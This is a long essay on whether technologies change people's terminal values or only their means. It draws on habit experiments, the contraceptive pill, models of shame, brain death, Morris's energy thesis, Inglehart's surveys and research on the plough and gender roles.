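People sometimes keep doing something after its purpose seems to have gone because a familiar place prompts them. In one field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than others did, even when it was stale, but the strength of their habit made no difference in a meeting room. They presumably hadn't come to value stale popcorn, or they would have eaten more of it in the meeting room too.

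Fear of how other people will react can also keep a practice going. Parents may follow a custom such as footbinding because they think their daughter couldn't otherwise marry. Allport's unwilling mother looks after her child for a similar reason at first. An observer in the first year might think she was devoted, and could tell the difference only by finding out what she does when nobody could discover or punish neglect.

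The practice may also still bring a benefit that the observer has missed. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) think this explains much of the apparent habit in experiments with snacks. Teams led by Pool and by Gera repeated the study by Tricomi and colleagues and found no effect of longer training, but most of their volunteers kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. Both teams suggested that a single day of training had already produced strong habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later.

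They therefore ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money as the reward. After training, one of the two rewards became a loss, so nobody had a reason to save it for later. About two-thirds of the students clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If practice had created habits, the three-day group would be expected to change less. Students who changed less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions.

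The researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' snack data and found that people who still liked the snack tended to press more for it. The correlations were modest, at about 0.2 and 0.28, so wanting the snack may explain only some of the pressing. Still, the experimenters were wrong to believe they had removed the benefit for everyone. An anthropologist who can't choose which benefit to remove is much more likely to make this mistake.

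### Whether older ends lie underneath

Even when someone has come to want money or the sea for its own sake, a sceptic can say that the new desire still serves an older, deeper one. According to Allport, McDougall traced a collector's love of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's devotion to a single parental instinct.

Mill thought the deeper end was always happiness. He thought this was consistent with what he said about money, because he held that the miser wants money as a part of his happiness and not as a means to it. In *Hedonism*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore accused Mill of "naked and glaring contradiction" for saying both that people desire only pleasure and that some desire money for itself.

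Even if Mill was consistent, his view gives little support to the claim that technology changes only the means. If money has become part of the miser's happiness, rather than only a means to it, then what he counts as a happy life has changed. He may once have preferred a sociable life with an empty safe to a lonely one with a full safe, and now prefer the opposite even when he understands all the consequences.

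The sceptic may mean only that the new desire grew out of an older one. Allport would agree, but he thought a motive's origin doesn't tell us what sustains it today. "Whatever drives, drives now," he wrote. To show that the older end still sustains the new desire, the sceptic would have to show that people would give up the desire if they learned it no longer served that end.

Allport gives the example of a good workman who once did careful work to win customers and praise. Now it earns him neither and may even lose him money. If he starts to cut corners when he learns this, careful work was probably a means for him, although he may have cared about it a little for its own sake, like the people of Society D with their ban. If he still works carefully, he has some reason other than customers and praise.

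But carrying on doesn't prove that he values the work. Allport mentions the writer W. E. Leonard, who remained just as afraid after tracing his phobia to a fright from a locomotive in early childhood. The fear no longer protected him from anything, but he couldn't get rid of it. So we should also ask whether the person would be glad to lose the desire. Leonard would presumably have taken a pill that cured him, while the workman might refuse one that made him careless. This test isn't perfect either, since a man whose love is hopeless may wish he could stop loving a woman even though he cares about her for her own sake.

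Mill might say that the workman refuses only because good work makes him happy. We could test this by offering him a pill that would leave him just as happy with shoddy work, much as we could test the people of Society C by offering them a drug that imitated the feeling of obedience.

Sailing has gone through something like this test. Steamships and engines took away most of its practical use, but people still spend their savings on sailing boats. Some of them want exercise or their neighbours' admiration, and would be as happy with a rowing machine or an expensive car. Others would rather sail than use an engine, even if it takes longer and nobody is watching. Someone who thinks technology changes only the means can say that these sailors want adventure, as people did before there were boats, but then has to explain why they would choose sailing over every other adventure.

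## How a technology changes what people value

After engines made sails unnecessary for transport, some people kept sailing for its own sake. Technologies also affect values by making some things possible for the first time, making others cheaper or safer, and influencing what parents teach their children. Only some of these effects change people's terminal values.

In 1967 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed the ways a society's values can change. As Nickel summarises them, people can acquire or abandon a value, or it can become more or less widespread. People can also rank it differently against other values, extend it to new things, or change the standard for judging whether they have achieved it.

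A washing machine could cause all of these changes. Suppose only the doctor's family in a small town cares about clean clothes. When washing machines arrive, the farmers acquire the value too, so it spreads through the town. They start to put cleanliness before thrift, wash their curtains as well as their shirts, and count a shirt as dirty after one day instead of seven.

It is unclear whether the farmers have new ends. A farmer who wants clean shirts only because his customers expect them has acquired a new means. The farmers' new priorities and higher standards could also result from washing taking less work. If their grandparents would have worn a fresh shirt every day had someone else washed it for free, both generations rank whole outcomes, including the work of washing, the same way.

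Learning a fact can also lead people to extend a value to new things without acquiring a new end. Someone who hates cruelty may start to object to some kinds of fishing after learning that fish feel pain.

Rescher's later list includes a kind of change that seems to concern only means. *Values and the Future*, a review in Reason magazine of a 1969 book that Rescher edited with the philosopher Kurt Baier, calls it "implementation retargetting". The name suggests a change in how people pursue a value, as when the doctor's family buys washing powder instead of a scrubbing board.

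The book also describes a game in which two groups of planners divided resources among 20 possible technologies, including fertility control, ocean farming and household robots. One group had to maximise gross national product and the other human freedom, yet they made similar choices. The reviewer in Reason attributes this mostly to the planners' similar backgrounds. But the same technologies may also promote both wealth and freedom, and if so, a society's choice of technologies is poor evidence of which it values more.

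### Options, costs and relationships

Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed Harvard's Program on Technology and Society, argued in *Technological Change* (1970) that technology affects values by creating new options. Once people can do something that was impossible before, they have to decide whether to do it, and their choices may lead them to rank their values differently. But a new option can also reveal a ranking people already had. A man who moves to the city as soon as the railway opens may have wanted to leave his village for years.

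Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways technology can change moral beliefs and practices. It can add options, make some choices easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, and change how people perceive a situation.

New options can bring new duties. Before mobile phones, nobody had to explain why they missed a call while they were out, but someone who carries one has to justify being unavailable. Technology can also make people follow a moral rule more or less strictly by changing how risky it is to break. People are ruder in anonymous online comments because they risk less, while a girl from a strict religious community may obey its rules more carefully when any of her friends could film her. Neither change in behavior shows a change of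 ends, since the rude commenter may always have wanted to insult people and the girl may obey only because of the cameras.

Transport and communications let people form relationships with others they would never otherwise have met. A gay teenager in a conservative village can move to a city and find friends and partners. He wanted company before he left, but he may come to care about particular people and a community that he didn't know existed. Danaher and Sætra add that robots might become a new kind of companion, although the two have disagreed about how valuable such relationships could be.

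Expectations within a family can change too. Danaher and Sætra cite research suggesting that washing machines, microwaves and ready meals gave women enough time to consider careers outside the home, and that people then began to expect this of them. Critics reply that families came to expect cleaner clothes instead, which kept women busy at home. On either account, a wife's duties changed, although she and her husband may have wanted a comfortable home and enough money all along.

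The contraceptive pill shifted power between men and women because a woman can take it without her partner's cooperation, which condoms require. Television changed perception. Van de Poel and the philosopher Olya Kudina note that its vivid pictures helped spread knowledge of environmental damage.

It is often hard to predict whether a mechanism will make people value something more or less. Danaher and Sætra think social media and faked videos have made it harder to find out what is true. People might respond by giving up on truth and seeking reassurance or a sense of belonging instead, or they might value truth more because it has become rare. The same difficulty could explain either response, so we can't use it to predict which will happen. The list of mechanisms is therefore more useful for finding possible causes of a change than for showing that technology caused it.

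### The pill in the Netherlands

The contraceptive pill is a standard example of a technology that changed morality. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra called it "a motor of moral change" because the Netherlands had a conservative sexual morality before the pill, which gave way in the decades after it. He also warned against overstating its effect, since many Dutch people kept the old morality and others might have given it up without the pill.

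Van de Poel explains the change through the decisions of individuals. The pill reduced the risk of pregnancy, which made sex outside marriage more attractive. More people chose it, and as their choices added up, public morality became more liberal without anyone having to intend it.

This explanation works only if many people already wanted a more liberal morality. Van de Poel reports that the researcher Evert Ketting suggested personal values had begun to shift by about 1963, when the pill reached the Netherlands, although the public norm was still traditional. The pill gave these people a safer way to act on values they already had, and their example may have shown others that the old norm had less support than it seemed to have.

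Dutch general practitioners changed their behaviour for a different reason. They had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the available ones often failed, and they didn't want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was so reliable that prescribing it seemed likely to prevent abortions. A doctor who had refused to prescribe contraceptives in order to limit abortions could therefore start prescribing them with the same aim.

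The pill was also less embarrassing to ask for, because women took it every day, whether or not they were having sex, and some took it for medical reasons. This advantage had little to do with casual sex. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used the pill, and van de Poel thinks it unlikely that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality. He points out that condoms had made casual sex less risky since the Middle Ages without producing a comparable change.

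The pill was reliable but had little effect on the abortion rate, which is harder to explain without new ends. Ketting argues that people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one. In the past, only very unwelcome pregnancies had led to abortion, but increasingly an unintended pregnancy was reason enough. This change could offset the fall in accidental pregnancies. For example, if the pill cut them from 100 to 25 while the share ending in abortion rose from 10% to 40%, there would still be 10 abortions.

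A couple in 1975 might mind an accidental pregnancy only because it would upset their other plans, such as a new job or a move to a smaller flat. Planning the pregnancy would then be a means to protect those plans. But if they would rather choose to have a child in May than have the same child in May by accident, with everything else in their lives the same, they value choosing for its own sake. A couple in 1955 might never have compared the two, because they had no reliable way to choose.

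### A model of shame

In the United States, 6% of women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with about 75% a century later. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports these figures and offers an explanation for both the change in behaviour and the decline of the shame attached to it.

Attitudes changed more slowly than behaviour. In 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women thought it was not wrong or only sometimes wrong. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%. Part of the gap may be generational, because the attitude figures cover women of all ages.

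Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues model a young woman who weighs what she would gain from premarital sex against the risk of having a child outside marriage. If we leave out differences in earning power between women, she is indifferent when her gain equals

l* = (1 − π) × [S(s) − P(e) + A(0) − A(1)]

π is the chance that contraception works, so 1 − π is the chance of pregnancy. S(s) is the shame a young woman would feel about a birth from premarital sex, given the effort s her parents put into instilling that shame. P(e) is how much of that shame she escapes because e other young women are also having premarital sex. A(0) is the value of her adult life without such a birth, and A(1) is its value with one. In the model, the birth reduces her earnings and her chance of marrying well. She will have premarital sex only if she gains more than l* from it.

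Suppose that shame counts for 40, the influence of her peers reduces this by 10, and the damage to her prospects counts for 70. The expression in brackets is then 100. If the chance of pregnancy is 0.5, her gain must be more than 50. If better contraception lowers the chance to 0.1, her gain only has to be more than 10. Many more women will meet this condition, even though they would feel just as ashamed as before if they had a child.

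Parents in the model want their daughter to have a good standard of living later, but don't count the enjoyment she might give up. Instilling shame takes time and effort, so they do it until a little more would cost them as much as it achieves:

(1 − π)² × L₁(l*) × S₁(s) × [D(0) − D(1)] = V₁(s)

The right-hand side is the burden on the parents of a little more effort. On the left, D(0) − D(1) is how much they would lose if their daughter had a child outside marriage, S₁(s) is the extra shame that a little more effort produces, and L₁(l*) measures how likely the daughter is to be close enough to indifference for the extra shame to change her decision.

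The chance of pregnancy is squared because it affects both how strongly shame deters a young woman and how much risk she avoids if she is deterred. Shame would follow only from a birth, so it deters her less when a birth is less likely. If the chance of pregnancy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the benefit of instilling more shame falls to a twenty-fifth, and parents should make less effort to instill it. However, if young women are much more likely to be close to indifference at the new threshold, shame could influence more of them, which would partly offset the fall.

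The model also helps explain why births outside marriage became more common while contraception improved. If 6% of women take a 50% risk of pregnancy, 3% become pregnant, whereas if 75% take a 10% risk, 7.5% do.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose some of the model's numbers to fit the United States around 2000. They then fed in the history of contraception over the twentieth century, and the model reproduced the rise in premarital sex and in births outside marriage. This shows that better contraception could have caused the change, but other things, such as the shift in personal values that van de Poel describes, could also have contributed.

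Other evidence suggests that people respond to the costs in the model. The French Civil Code of 1804 barred the authorities from asking who a child's father was, so men could avoid supporting their children, and at about the same time French hospitals had to start accepting abandoned babies. In 1816, about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the laws, because many mothers had moved to Paris after becoming pregnant.

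Shame still seemed to matter in the 1990s. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a survey of American school pupils who were interviewed twice in the middle of that decade. They combined girls' answers to eleven questions about sex, pregnancy and religion into a single measure of shame. Among girls who had not had sex by the first interview, those with shame scores one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points less likely to have sex before the second. They were also about 2.5 points more likely to have sex in that period if the share of girls at their school who had already had sex was one standard deviation higher. Both results fit the model, although they don't show that parents had instilled the shame.

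### Whether the daughters had new ends

The parents' ends never change in the model. They want their daughters to live well, and instilling shame is a means to this. When contraception makes shame less useful, they instill less of it, just as Society A stopped avoiding a food once it was safe to eat.

The daughters are a harder case, because shame is part of their own utility. Imagine that a woman in 1900 and her great-granddaughter could each have a child outside marriage without harming her income, marriage prospects or reputation. The older woman might still lose 40 units of utility from shame, and the younger one only 20. They would value the same outcome differently even though they know the same facts.

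Stigler and Becker could reply that the two women dislike shame equally, and that their upbringing changed only what makes them feel it. This would be convincing if the older woman regarded her shame as just an unpleasant side effect. We could test this by offering her a contraceptive that never fails, complete secrecy and a drug that prevents shame. If she gladly accepted all three, she had abstained only to avoid the consequences, but if she refused because she didn't want to become someone who could do wrong without minding, she valued chastity for its own sake.

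We can't tell from the model which she would do. In the model a woman feels shame only if she has a child, so a woman with perfect contraception would feel none. But people have also condemned premarital sex in itself. When a New Haven magistrate fined an unmarried couple in 1648, he called it "a sin which lays them open to shame and punishment". Premarital sex accounted for 69% of all criminal cases there between 1710 and 1750.

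Other laws seem to have been more about money. An English statute of 1610 sent a woman to a house of correction for a year if she had a child outside marriage who might need parish support. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that churches and states stigmatised premarital sex partly to limit what they spent on charity. The magistrate and the parish may have wanted the same behaviour for different reasons.

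How parents responded to better contraception is some evidence of why they taught their daughters chastity. If many taught it less because pregnancy had become easier to avoid, they had taught it at least partly as a means of preventing pregnancy. But a mother might still have valued her own chastity for its own sake, because her parents raised her to, and not have thought it worth the effort to raise her daughter the same way. Society's ends would then have changed from one generation to the next without any woman changing her mind.

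### Groups that changed differently

Some American parents, such as the evangelicals Nickel mentions, kept teaching chastity after the pill became available. Perhaps they valued chastity as an end, or thought that God would punish those who abandoned it. Better contraception would not change either motive.

Black Americans also had a different experience of birth control. They had lacked control over their reproduction under slavery, and Nickel writes that they had only recently and precariously regained it. Forced sterilisation and other methods of limiting births, including the pill, then helped to stigmatise Black women for having children.

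Nickel calls such divergence between groups differential value change. He admits that it is hard to say which values Black Americans held before and after. The two groups might even have shared an important end. One woman's family might expect her to have a child every two years, while another woman's doctor presses her to have none. If both want to decide for themselves, the first may welcome a birth control clinic and the second may distrust it. Their opposite attitudes would then come from their circumstances.

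Social media may also have affected groups differently. People choose whom to follow and their feeds adjust to those choices, so they may hear mostly from people like themselves. Nickel thinks that groups with moderately different values can drift far apart in this way, often without noticing, though he adds that researchers still disagree about how it works. But the groups also hear different claims about the world. Two groups could become furious with each other over immigration because they believe different things about crime and wages, even if their terminal values are no further apart than before.

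New values can also develop within a single activity, as they did for Nickel's teenager on the early internet. Nickel thinks this is most likely when a technology is changing quickly and its users are young, because young users are forming their values while learning to use it. People may then keep the new values separate from the rest of their lives. For example, many people accept automated monitoring at work that they would reject at home, and the conflict appears only when they start working from home.

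Nickel leaves open whether such values belong to a person or to a context. We can compare people's ends by treating the context as part of the outcome. Someone can consistently prefer to be monitored at the office but not at home. She may not yet have a preference about whether an office in her bedroom should be monitored.

### Ventilators and brain death

Before mechanical ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity usually stopped at nearly the same time, so doctors rarely had to decide which of them mattered most. A ventilator can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working. As Danaher and Sætra explain, this let doctors preserve organs for donation that they would previously have lost. It also raised the question of whether doctors should keep bodies alive for that purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that this was acceptable, preferably with the donor's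 earlier consent, and brain death became a new way of understanding death.

Two doctors could agree about everything happening in a patient's body and still disagree about whether to remove the heart. Further tests wouldn't settle this, so they would have to decide what they cared about in a living patient, much as Aramis's planners had to decide what they wanted from a transport system. Doctors would face this decision even though they could say that their ends had not changed, since they still wanted to save lives and still refused to kill one patient to help another.

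Many people had probably never thought about this, so they could accept brain death without reversing an earlier preference. But a family who believed that a life was sacred as long as the heart was beating would have had to give up something they already valued, or at least value it in fewer cases, to accept the new definition.

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts such as brain death shape the effects of a technology. A ventilator alone doesn't settle whether a surgeon may take someone's heart, but once a hospital classifies the person as dead, it can apply its rules about corpses instead of its rules about patients.

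Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel have also studied brain death, along with the pill and the early pregnancy test. They argue that such technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people uncertain about what is right. For example, a family at a bedside in the 1960s could see a chest rising and falling and hear a doctor say there was no hope. Even if they had known exactly what they valued in every situation they had met before, they might not have known what was right in this one.

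### New situations and new values

Van de Poel and Kudina explain how such uncertainty can lead to new values. They borrow Dewey's idea of an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. When a technology creates such a situation, people's immediate reaction to it conflicts with the values they bring from earlier experience. They try to work out what to do, and may revise their values as a result.

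Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of Jane, who has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She is very hungry and wants all four, but she also believes in fairness. She finds out that Bob is less hungry and concludes that it would be fair to take three. They call this value dynamism, because she has reinterpreted fairness for one situation. If she and many others reached similar conclusions in other situations, their society might come to think of fairness as giving according to need rather than equally, which would be value adaptation.

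Van de Poel and Kudina also give an example of what they call value emergence, in a society with no idea of fairness. People keep all the food they can get, and those who go without become angry. Since anyone may be hungry on another day, they eventually find that sharing works better, and it becomes a general value. But these people already wanted to eat and presumably disliked quarrelling, so sharing could begin as a means of getting food and avoiding quarrels. It would become an end only if some of them came to want it even when they had plenty of food and nobody would complain.

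Google Glass, which went on sale in the 2010s, was a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection. Google promised to protect the wearer's control over their own data. That promise didn't protect other people in a restaurant or locker room, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them. In response, people began to describe privacy in new ways, including as how strangers should behave towards each other in public. But these descriptions may have put into words an end people already had, since most people would have objected to a stranger secretly filming them in a locker room long before they had a reason to discuss it.

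The "right to be forgotten" is similar. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of a teacher who loses a job over an old Facebook photograph showing bottles of alcohol. In 2014 people in Europe gained a right to demand the removal of some material about them from the internet. The desire not to be defined forever by one's past is older. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. When records were on paper, most embarrassing moments were forgotten without any effort. The internet made forgetting difficult, so people had to fight for it.

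Sustainability is van de Poel and Kudina's example of value emergence. The word dates from 1713, when it was used about forests in Germany, but sustainability became a global concern only in the late twentieth century, after people had learned the dangers of industry from pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters. Someone who wants to protect forests so that her grandchildren can live well is applying new information to an old end. If she would also want to protect a forest that no human or animal would ever need, she values it for its own sake. That end may be new to her, though others may have held it before.

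Van de Poel and Kudina define values as tools that people use to evaluate situations, carry over from earlier experience, and share to some extent. People can replace a tool but keep its purpose, as when a doctor adopts a better test for the same disease. Under this definition, people who revise their values may be looking for a better way to judge whether they are getting what they have always wanted, or they may have come to want something else.

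### Autonomy, health and affection

Danaher and Sætra point out that new technologies have always challenged people's idea of privacy. The mechanisms they list give some reason to expect technology to challenge other values too, because almost everything people care about depends on their options, their relationships or how they see the world. They don't claim that technology decides the outcome, since ideologies and institutions also affect it.

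Someone who thinks ends are constant can reply that people wanted autonomy, health and affection both before and after the pill. Danaher and Sætra's own account of contraception partly supports this reply. They describe sexual intimacy as an important human value that contraception made easier to obtain, so at least one end in their example stayed the same.

The COVID-19 pandemic also shows how people's priorities can shift while their ends stay the same. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research suggesting that early in the pandemic, health and safety became more important to people relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, and that this change later partly reversed. We would expect a reversal if people ranked whole outcomes the same way throughout, while the danger grew and then receded.

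But a list of ends that survived doesn't show that technology left people's ends unchanged, because it omits any that disappeared. Suppose the woman in 1900 valued autonomy, health, affection and chastity, each for its own sake, and her great-granddaughter values only the first three. The reply is right about those three, but chastity is not an end for the great-granddaughter as it was for the older woman.

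Autonomy is also a very broad description. The older woman may have wanted to choose her own husband and run her own household without ever wishing to decide how many children to have. If she would have wanted to decide once she knew she safely could, the pill gave her great-granddaughter a better means to an end they shared. But if she would have preferred to leave the number to God even with a safe and reliable pill available, the two women wanted different things, although both wanted to run their own lives.

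## Farming, industry and the values of whole societies

The contraceptive pill affected one part of life within a few decades. Farming and fossil fuels changed how people ate, worked, travelled and governed themselves, and some societies have had thousands of years to adjust to farming. If technology changes only the means, people's ends should have stayed the same through these changes.

### Morris on energy and hierarchy

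The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that long-term changes in values come from changes in how societies capture energy. He distinguishes societies that live by foraging, by farming and by burning fossil fuels. Each source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind of society rewards particular values. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, describes a pattern that we can set out like this:

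| Attitude | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hierarchies of power, wealth and gender | Less tolerant | More tolerant | Less tolerant again |
| To violence between people | Most tolerant | Less tolerant | Least tolerant |

The three hierarchies follow the pattern to different degrees, but energy could plausibly affect all of them. Foragers who move camp every few weeks can't store much, so nobody gets far richer than anyone else, and someone who dislikes a bossy hunter can join another band. Farmers can't take their fields with them, so whoever controls the land can make them obey. An industrial employer needs people who can read, learn new jobs and move to another city, and loses money by refusing to hire women.

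Such pressures can change a society's values without changing anyone's mind. According to the Commonwealth Club's announcement of a 2015 talk by Morris, people in forager bands who value equality but are ready to settle problems violently "do better". Suppose half the people in a region live in villages that prize obedience, half live in villages that prize equality, and all children take on their parents' values. The obedient villages dig better canals, so their population grows 10% more in each generation. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, they will have 1.1^20, or 6.7, times as many people as the others. Obedience will then be the value of 87% of the region, though no villager chose it for the sake of canals.

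The claim about technology would then be false of the region, even though it was true of every person who lived there. But Morris also thinks that all three kinds of society share a core of concerns, such as fairness. A forager might think it unfair for one man to own all the land, while a farmer thinks it fair because the owner protects the village from raiders. If the farmer would change his mind on learning that the raiders had gone, the two differ over facts and circumstances. But suppose he thinks some people are born to rule, and would still think so if the village needed no protection. Then he wants a different kind of society from the forager, though both call what they want fair.

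Few peasants could write, so we have little direct evidence of what they valued. The landlords, priests and officials who could write had good reasons to describe hierarchy as natural. A peasant who bowed to his lord may have thought the lord deserved it, or may only have feared a beating. How people behaved in farming societies is therefore better evidence of what those societies rewarded than of what most of their members valued for its own sake.

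### Korsgaard's reply

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) replies to Morris in the same volume, in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, objecting that people hold their values as true. Someone who believes in equality thinks that other people really matter as much as she does. If she came to see this belief as only a device for helping industrial societies run smoothly, it would stop guiding her. So if values are useful in the way Morris describes, it is only because people see them as more than useful.

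Morris answers that there are no moral values apart from those that people in actual societies hold, so he sees no further standard that farmers' values failed to meet. This is a view about what is valuable, and it doesn't settle whether people would keep a value once they accepted his explanation of it.

Some people would probably keep a value after learning why it spread. Many parents accept that they love their children because people who loved theirs left more descendants, and knowing this doesn't make them love their children any less. Explaining how a value spread doesn't show that it is mistaken, but it can give people a reason to doubt the value if it would have spread whether or not it was correct. On Morris's account, farming would have favoured hierarchy even if hierarchy were a great injustice, so a thoughtful landlord who learned this should have become less confident that hierarchy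 was just. Someone who believes in equality today should likewise become less confident, unless she has reasons for her belief that don't depend on its being common.

Morris expects the next change in how we capture energy to make today's most cherished values useless, perhaps fairly soon. If that happens, people who wanted equality only for its benefits would probably give it up once they noticed that the benefits had gone. People who value it in the way Korsgaard describes would probably keep it for at least a generation, even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

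If she is right that people don't hold their moral values as means to something else, a change from prizing hierarchy to prizing equality is less likely to be only a change of means. To defend the claim that technology changes only the means, one would have to show that farmers and city-dwellers wanted different things only because they held different beliefs about rulers, women and the gods.

### Inglehart's two hypotheses

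Inglehart's theory covers a shorter period and relies on surveys. His first hypothesis is that people give priority to whatever is scarce. This is consistent with their ends staying the same, as the example of the strict landlord showed.

His second hypothesis is that people's basic priorities form before adulthood and mostly stay the same afterwards. A woman who grew up hungry and became rich at 40 should therefore still put security first, while an equally rich neighbour who never went hungry should care more about freedom.

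Inglehart measured these priorities by asking people to choose between goals for their country. He called those who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices "materialists", and those who chose free speech and more say in government "postmaterialists". In six western European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, while the two groups were about equally common among the youngest adults. Inglehart followed the same generations through later surveys and found that they mostly hadn't become more materialist with age, so ageing doesn't seem to explain the gap.

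If he is right, a country's priorities can change long after its circumstances do. Suppose that 80% of people who grew up poor put security first, and 30% of those who grew up comfortable do. When 90% of adults grew up poor, 75% of all adults put security first. Fifty years later, when only 10% of adults grew up poor, the figure is 35%. Younger people replacing older ones who died would explain this fall, even if everyone kept the same priorities for life.

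The second hypothesis is harder to reconcile with constant ends, because the rich woman and her neighbour now face the same prices and have the same income. They may have different utility functions, in which case economic growth has changed what each generation wants. Or the older woman may expect hard times to return, and fill her cellar with tinned food because she has seen shops empty within a week and her neighbour hasn't. We could test this second explanation by finding out whether she would still prefer security to freedom if she were sure that neither she nor her family would ever go hungry again.

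We can't distinguish between these possibilities using Inglehart's questions. Hardly anyone wants low inflation for its own sake, so people who choose it do so partly because of what they think inflation would do to them.

### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped found, has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. By 2022 it had collected answers from about 406,000 people in the 76 countries it had surveyed more than once. Over the same period many poor countries became much richer, and mobile phones and the internet reached most of the world. Some social scientists had expected such changes to make countries' values more alike.

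Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The differences grew most on questions about whether individuals should be free to live as they like or obey their group. The standard deviation of countries' averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on whether euthanasia is, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

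Here are some of the changes, with justifiability on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Question | Country | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
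| Responsibility is important in a child | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience. People in Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

The overall trend is weaker than these examples suggest. Averaged over all 40 questions, countries moved only slightly away from the world's typical answer. Among 33 countries with surveys in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. The questions leave out many things people care about, so countries may have become more alike in other ways.

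The surveys partly support Morris and Inglehart. Over the whole period, similar income was the best predictor of similar values between countries. But geography has become more important, with the standardised effect of geographic proximity rising from 0.16 in the first round of surveys to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also have more similar values, even after accounting for income and distance.

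Wealth also seems to go with different values in different places. Richer countries in Europe have values that differ more from the world's typical answer, but Asia and Africa show no clear link. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. If income alone determined priorities, we would expect their answers to become more similar, or at least not to move apart.

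Someone who thinks people in both places have the same ends can attribute their different answers to other circumstances. Hong Kong, for example, passed from British to Chinese sovereignty in 1997. A parent there may also depend more on a son's marriage for support in old age, and so worry more if he is gay. With enough such differences we could explain almost any pair of answers, much as an economist can explain almost any purchase by assuming a suitable shadow price.

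The survey doesn't cover people's reasons for their answers. A mother on a farm may want an obedient child because a disobedient one could walk behind a tractor, while a mother who works in an office may want a child who can argue with a teacher. Both may want above all for their children to do well. Or the mother on the farm may think that children owe their parents obedience even when the parents are wrong and disobeying would do no harm. The survey would record her answer as "obedience" either way.

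### The plough

Some differences between countries' values may be much older than the surveys. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests the economist Ester Boserup's 1970 argument that attitudes to women's work go back to the tools people once farmed with.

A plough takes a strong grip and upper body to control, especially when an animal is pulling it, so it gives men an advantage that a hoe or digging stick doesn't. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. Hoeing is easier to combine with looking after a small child, because a mother can stop at any moment and there is no ox that could injure the child. On Boserup's account, men in plough societies therefore worked in the fields and women worked at home, and people came to believe that women belonged at home. Their descendants kept this belief after leaving farming.

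Alesina and colleagues started with anthropologists' records of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. Women did a smaller share of the farm work in groups that used the plough, a difference of 0.88 on a five-point scale after the researchers allowed for climate, livestock and how developed each society was. They then used a map of the world's languages to estimate what share of each country's people today descend from plough users.

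In a country where everyone has such ancestors, they estimate that women's participation in the labour force is about 12 percentage points lower than in an otherwise similar country where nobody does. Women's average participation across countries is 51%. The share of firms with a female owner is about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament about 5 points lower. Still, the plough accounts for only 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries.

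Plough use may also have affected attitudes. In surveys between 1999 and 2004, the share of people who agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. Agreement is about 19 percentage points higher in districts where everyone descends from plough users than in those where nobody does. When Alesina and colleagues compare only districts within the same country, the difference falls to 10 points and is less certain, and the difference in women's employment disappears.

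They suspect this is because a district is a poor guide to a person's ancestry. In censuses from eight countries that record each woman's ethnic group, women from plough-using groups are on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. The pattern holds in six of the countries but not in Mongolia, where people lived mostly from herding, or in the Philippines, where the reason is unknown.

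### Wheat, millet and cause

Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues use what economists call an instrument, here something that affected whether people adopted the plough but could affect women's work today only through the plough.

Alesina and colleagues based their instrumental variables for plough use on soil and climate. They measured how much of the land within 200 kilometres of each group's traditional home could grow each of two kinds of grain. Wheat, barley and rye have short planting seasons and need a lot of land, so a plough helps greatly. Sorghum and millet grow on thinner soil or steeper land and give farmers more time to plant, so a plough helps less. People use both kinds for porridge, bread and drink, and the yields are similar.

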